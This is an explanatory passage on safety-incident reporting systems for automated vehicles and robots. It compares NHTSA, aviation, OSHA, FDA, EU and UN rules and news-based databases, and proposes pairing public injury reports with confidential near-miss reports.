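Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items in a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had withheld the written account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Lambert's outlet, Electrek, has been matching Tesla's reports to local news stories by city, vehicle and time of day to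 find out what happened.

Redacting the account of a crash can hide the most important fact about it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the explanation of why the cars had stopped. But the company discloses accounts of at least some of its robotaxi crashes, including the one in Dallas, which makes it harder to argue that every account of a driver-assistance crash is a trade secret.

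Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, wants a strong presumption in favour of publishing details of crashes on public roads. The insurers' institute would ban companies from withholding entire crash accounts. NHTSA replies that the law stops it from releasing confidential business information. But in its order, NHTSA asks companies to tailor confidentiality requests narrowly and warns that it may reject them, so it could probably be stricter without a new law.

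Some crashes are missing from the data because companies must report only those they learn about. Consumer Reports cites federal investigators' findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when the investigators called. Ford received data from its cars for development work but had not designed that system to transmit information about crashes.

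This rule favors companies that know less about their crashes. Suppose two carmakers' systems have the same number of crashes over the same distance, but one company learns of 95% of its crashes and the other of 30%. The first will appear to have about three times as many. Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, according to Lambert, and its high mileage and extensive data collection may explain part of that share. Consumer Reports proposes requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to look for crashes. NHTSA answered that "notice" already covers information from any source, but that doesn't help when a company has arranged not to receive the information.

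### What Cruise left out

Compulsory reports can also be false. The day after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company met NHTSA and California officials. Staff played a video of the collision but did not mention the dragging, although senior employees already knew about it. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with the playback. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both omitted the dragging.

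The omission mattered because the dragging was the new failure mode. Officials who read only about the initial impact could reasonably have concluded that the software was not the main problem.

The legal duty still mattered because it let the authorities punish the omission. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage and software updates, so the agency has sought this information from at least one company it distrusted.

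A confidential system would have been a poor substitute. Somebody had been badly hurt, the public had an immediate interest in knowing why, and the company already held the evidence. Cruise's conduct supports letting investigators obtain the original recordings more than it supports making reports voluntary.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The model for confidential reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

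The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

Pilots who report also get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation it learns about in another way if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Accidents and crimes get no protection.

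Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, ten times as many as NHTSA expects under its order. When analysts spot a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After such alerts, airports have changed confusing markings and publishers have corrected misleading charts. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so these fixes are better evidence that the system works than the fall in accidents is.

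The reports can't be used to calculate rates, as NASA warns users of the database. Suppose staff working with a fleet of 1,000 robots have 2,400 near misses in a year and report 10% of them, or 240. The next year, near misses fall by a third to 1,600, but a campaign raises the share reported to 25%. That produces 400 reports, two-thirds more than the year before.

Incomplete reporting matters much less for finding out which failures exist. If staff report one near miss in ten, a failure mode that has caused 29 near misses has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one report.

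The system would be hard to copy directly for robots. Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away the licence they need to work. Warehouse workers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, so protection would have to cover dismissal and discipline. Anonymity is also difficult in a small industry. If only one company is testing a humanoid in a shipyard, readers could identify it from an incident report that mentions the robot and the setting, even with the company's name removed.

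### Reports from workplaces and operating theatres

For most robots outside traffic, the main American source of incident reports is a general rule on workplace injuries. Employers must report a death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. The rule applies to every kind of machine, so researchers have to search the descriptions in the reports to find incidents involving robots.

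Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots were involved in 54, which typically caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States*, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in a national census of workplace deaths. In most of these cases a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance.

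These studies are useful for deciding which hazards to guard against. They can't show how dangerous robots are per hour, because nobody collects data on the hours, and they miss any accident whose description calls the robot a "cart" or a "machine". None of the example pilot's 40 interventions or three near misses would have been reportable. Nor would an injury to a visitor, because the rule covers only employees.

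Incidents involving a delivery robot on a pavement can fall outside both federal reporting systems. NHTSA's order applies to vehicles made mainly for public roads, which probably excludes the robot, and a pedestrian who trips over it is not the operator's employee, so workplace reporting rules do not apply. Any duty to report then comes from the city, as it does under Chicago's permit.

Surgical robots are subject to stricter reporting rules, even though a surgeon controls most of their movements. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Regulators can therefore require reports of some near misses, at least where the manufacturer has technical evidence of the fault.

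*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) found 10,624 reports between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Because the main manufacturer published how many operations its robots had performed, the paper could also estimate a rate of about 83 reported deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations since 2007, with no clear trend. Reports multiplied over the period mainly because surgeons used the robots more. The true rate could be higher because hospitals don't report everything, but some of the patients would have been harmed even without a robot.

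The FDA's experience also shows that keeping reports confidential can hide risks from the people who use a device. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had been reporting many malfunctions to a database that doctors could not see. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have greatly underestimated how often staplers failed. The FDA ended the practice and released the data.

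### European and United Nations rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. The authorities do not have to publish the reports. For robots that count as machinery, equivalent duties do not apply until August 2028. Until then, if a robot injures a warehouse worker, the incident falls mainly under national rules on workplace accidents.

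The EU AI Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions are stricter than those for most American pilots. A provider needs an approved plan, the informed consent of the people tested and a way to stop the test, and must report any serious incident. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. However, the Act's 2024 text allows such tests for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, so most robot pilots would fall outside these rules. The main duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. The public also cannot see a test's entry in the EU database unless the provider agrees.

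Many countries outside the United States approve cars under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires a manufacturer to notify the approval authority of "any safety-critical occurrence the manufacturer becomes aware of", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. This wording has the same weakness as NHTSA's, because a manufacturer that collects less data learns of fewer occurrences. The five-second window that carmakers want in the United States also comes from this regulation. UN Regulation 157, on cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane, also requires manufacturers to have a process for reporting critical incidents to the authority.

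Under both regulations, information goes to officials and not to the public. Popa notes that the Dutch authority's file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed, so European drivers can't use it to fill the gaps left by redactions in Tesla's American reports.

### Databases built from the news

Where no law requires reports, public databases rely mostly on the press. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and summarise news stories about AI incidents. At the AI Incident Database, editors review cases that people submit. Both databases are free and international, and they include robots that no regulator tracks. Most of the public evidence about malfunctioning Unitree humanoids comes from sources like these.

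Journalists cover events that somebody filmed or that involve a famous company, so a database built from news reports will include a humanoid that kicks a child at a show but miss one that drops a crate behind a fence. A lack of entries is no evidence that a robot is safe. News reports can also get details wrong. Fox News's explanation for one Unitree H1 malfunction seems to belong to a different incident, and an automated summary could easily repeat such a mistake.

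The Machine Record traces its entries to documents from regulators and courts as well, which makes them easier to check. But its entries have the same limits as those documents. For example, it dates the Dallas crash only to September, because NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but withholds the day.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | What it has led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
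| US order on automated vehicles | Named companies | Crashes with harm or certain damage | Regulator, and the public with redactions | Investigations and independent studies |
| US aviation reports | Anyone involved in a flight | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe | NASA, then the public without names | Safety alerts, corrected charts and markings |
| US workplace reports | Employers | Death, amputation, loss of an eye, hospital admission | OSHA, and partly the public | Studies of how robots injure workers |
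| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death, serious injury, dangerous malfunction | FDA and the public | Studies of faults, and one estimated rate |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Too early to judge |
| UN Regulation 171 | Manufacturers | Safety-critical occurrences | Approval authorities | Little that the public can check |
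| Press databases | Journalists and volunteers | Newsworthiness | Everyone | Examples of failure modes, without rates |

### Public reports of harm, protected reports of near misses

Experience with these systems suggests using both mandatory public reports and confidential ones, each for the kind of event where it has worked best. Operators would have to publish every injury and the hours their robots had worked, while staff could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish anyone.

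The public half would also need reports from operators that had no injuries. Suppose 100 pilots like the example ran for a total of 500,000 robot-hours, and ten of them had one injury each. The pooled rate would be one injury per 50,000 hours, with a 95% range from one per 27,000 to one per 104,000. A single pilot with no injuries could show only that the rate was below one per 1,670 hours. If only the ten operators with an injury filed reports, readers would see ten injuries in 50,000 hours and overestimate the rate tenfold. Pooling would still hide differences between sites, so operators should also report the type of robot and workplace.

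The confidential half would help operators find rarer failure modes. A failure mode that causes a near miss every 50,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of appearing in any one pilot, but it would appear about ten times across all 100 pilots. If staff reported 10% of near misses, the shared system would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one report of it. If they reported 30%, the chance would be 95%.

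Companies might try to pass off injuries as near misses to keep them confidential. The aviation rule that accidents get no protection is a good defence against this, and a robot version could make public any forceful contact with a person, even if it left no mark. Protection should also cover only the report itself, so that investigators could still use the same facts if they found them in the robot's log.

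The hidden stapler reports show what can go wrong when reports are kept confidential. The body that receives near-miss reports should therefore publish how many it gets for each failure mode, with a description that another operator could act on. For example, "Person detector slow to recognise people carrying large boxes" is enough for a competitor to run its own test, and it doesn't identify the picker or the warehouse. If so few robots exist that any description would identify the company, the body could wait for a second report or negotiate the wording, unless the danger is urgent.

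Operators may object that publishing robot-hours reveals how well their business is doing. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city, and quarterly totals by type of site would reveal little about a single customer. Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a company may discourage near-miss reports if an injured worker's lawyer could later use them to show that it knew about a hazard. Barring that use would encourage reporting but could leave the worker without important evidence, so legislators would have to decide how much protection the extra reports justify.

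### How to tell whether sharing speeds learning

No experiment has shown that this arrangement makes robots safer sooner, but one is feasible. A regulator or an insurer could recruit 100 warehouses and choose 50 at random to receive the shared alerts for the first year. It would then measure how often, per robot-hour, failure modes already reported elsewhere happen again. All 100 warehouses would need independent cameras or sensors, because staff who receive the alerts might report more incidents.

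Suppose known failure modes recurred 40 times in the warehouses without alerts and 20 times in those with them, over equal hours. If alerts had no effect, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. If the counts were four and two, chance could easily explain the gap, so the trial should count near misses, which are common, rather than injuries.

The cameras could also make near-miss counts more useful by showing what share of near misses staff report. If they recorded 50 near misses at a few sites and staff had reported ten of them, the estimated reporting rate would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 34%. Repeating the check each year would show whether reports rose because there were more near misses or because staff reported a larger share of them.

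A shorter delay between the first report of a failure mode and a fix at other companies would also be good evidence that sharing helps. It can't help when events come too close together, as when two companies' robots hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. But robots' trouble with glass had been known since 1997, from a museum. If operators with access to the alerts kept having failures that others had already described, the reports would be adding paperwork without anybody learning much from them.
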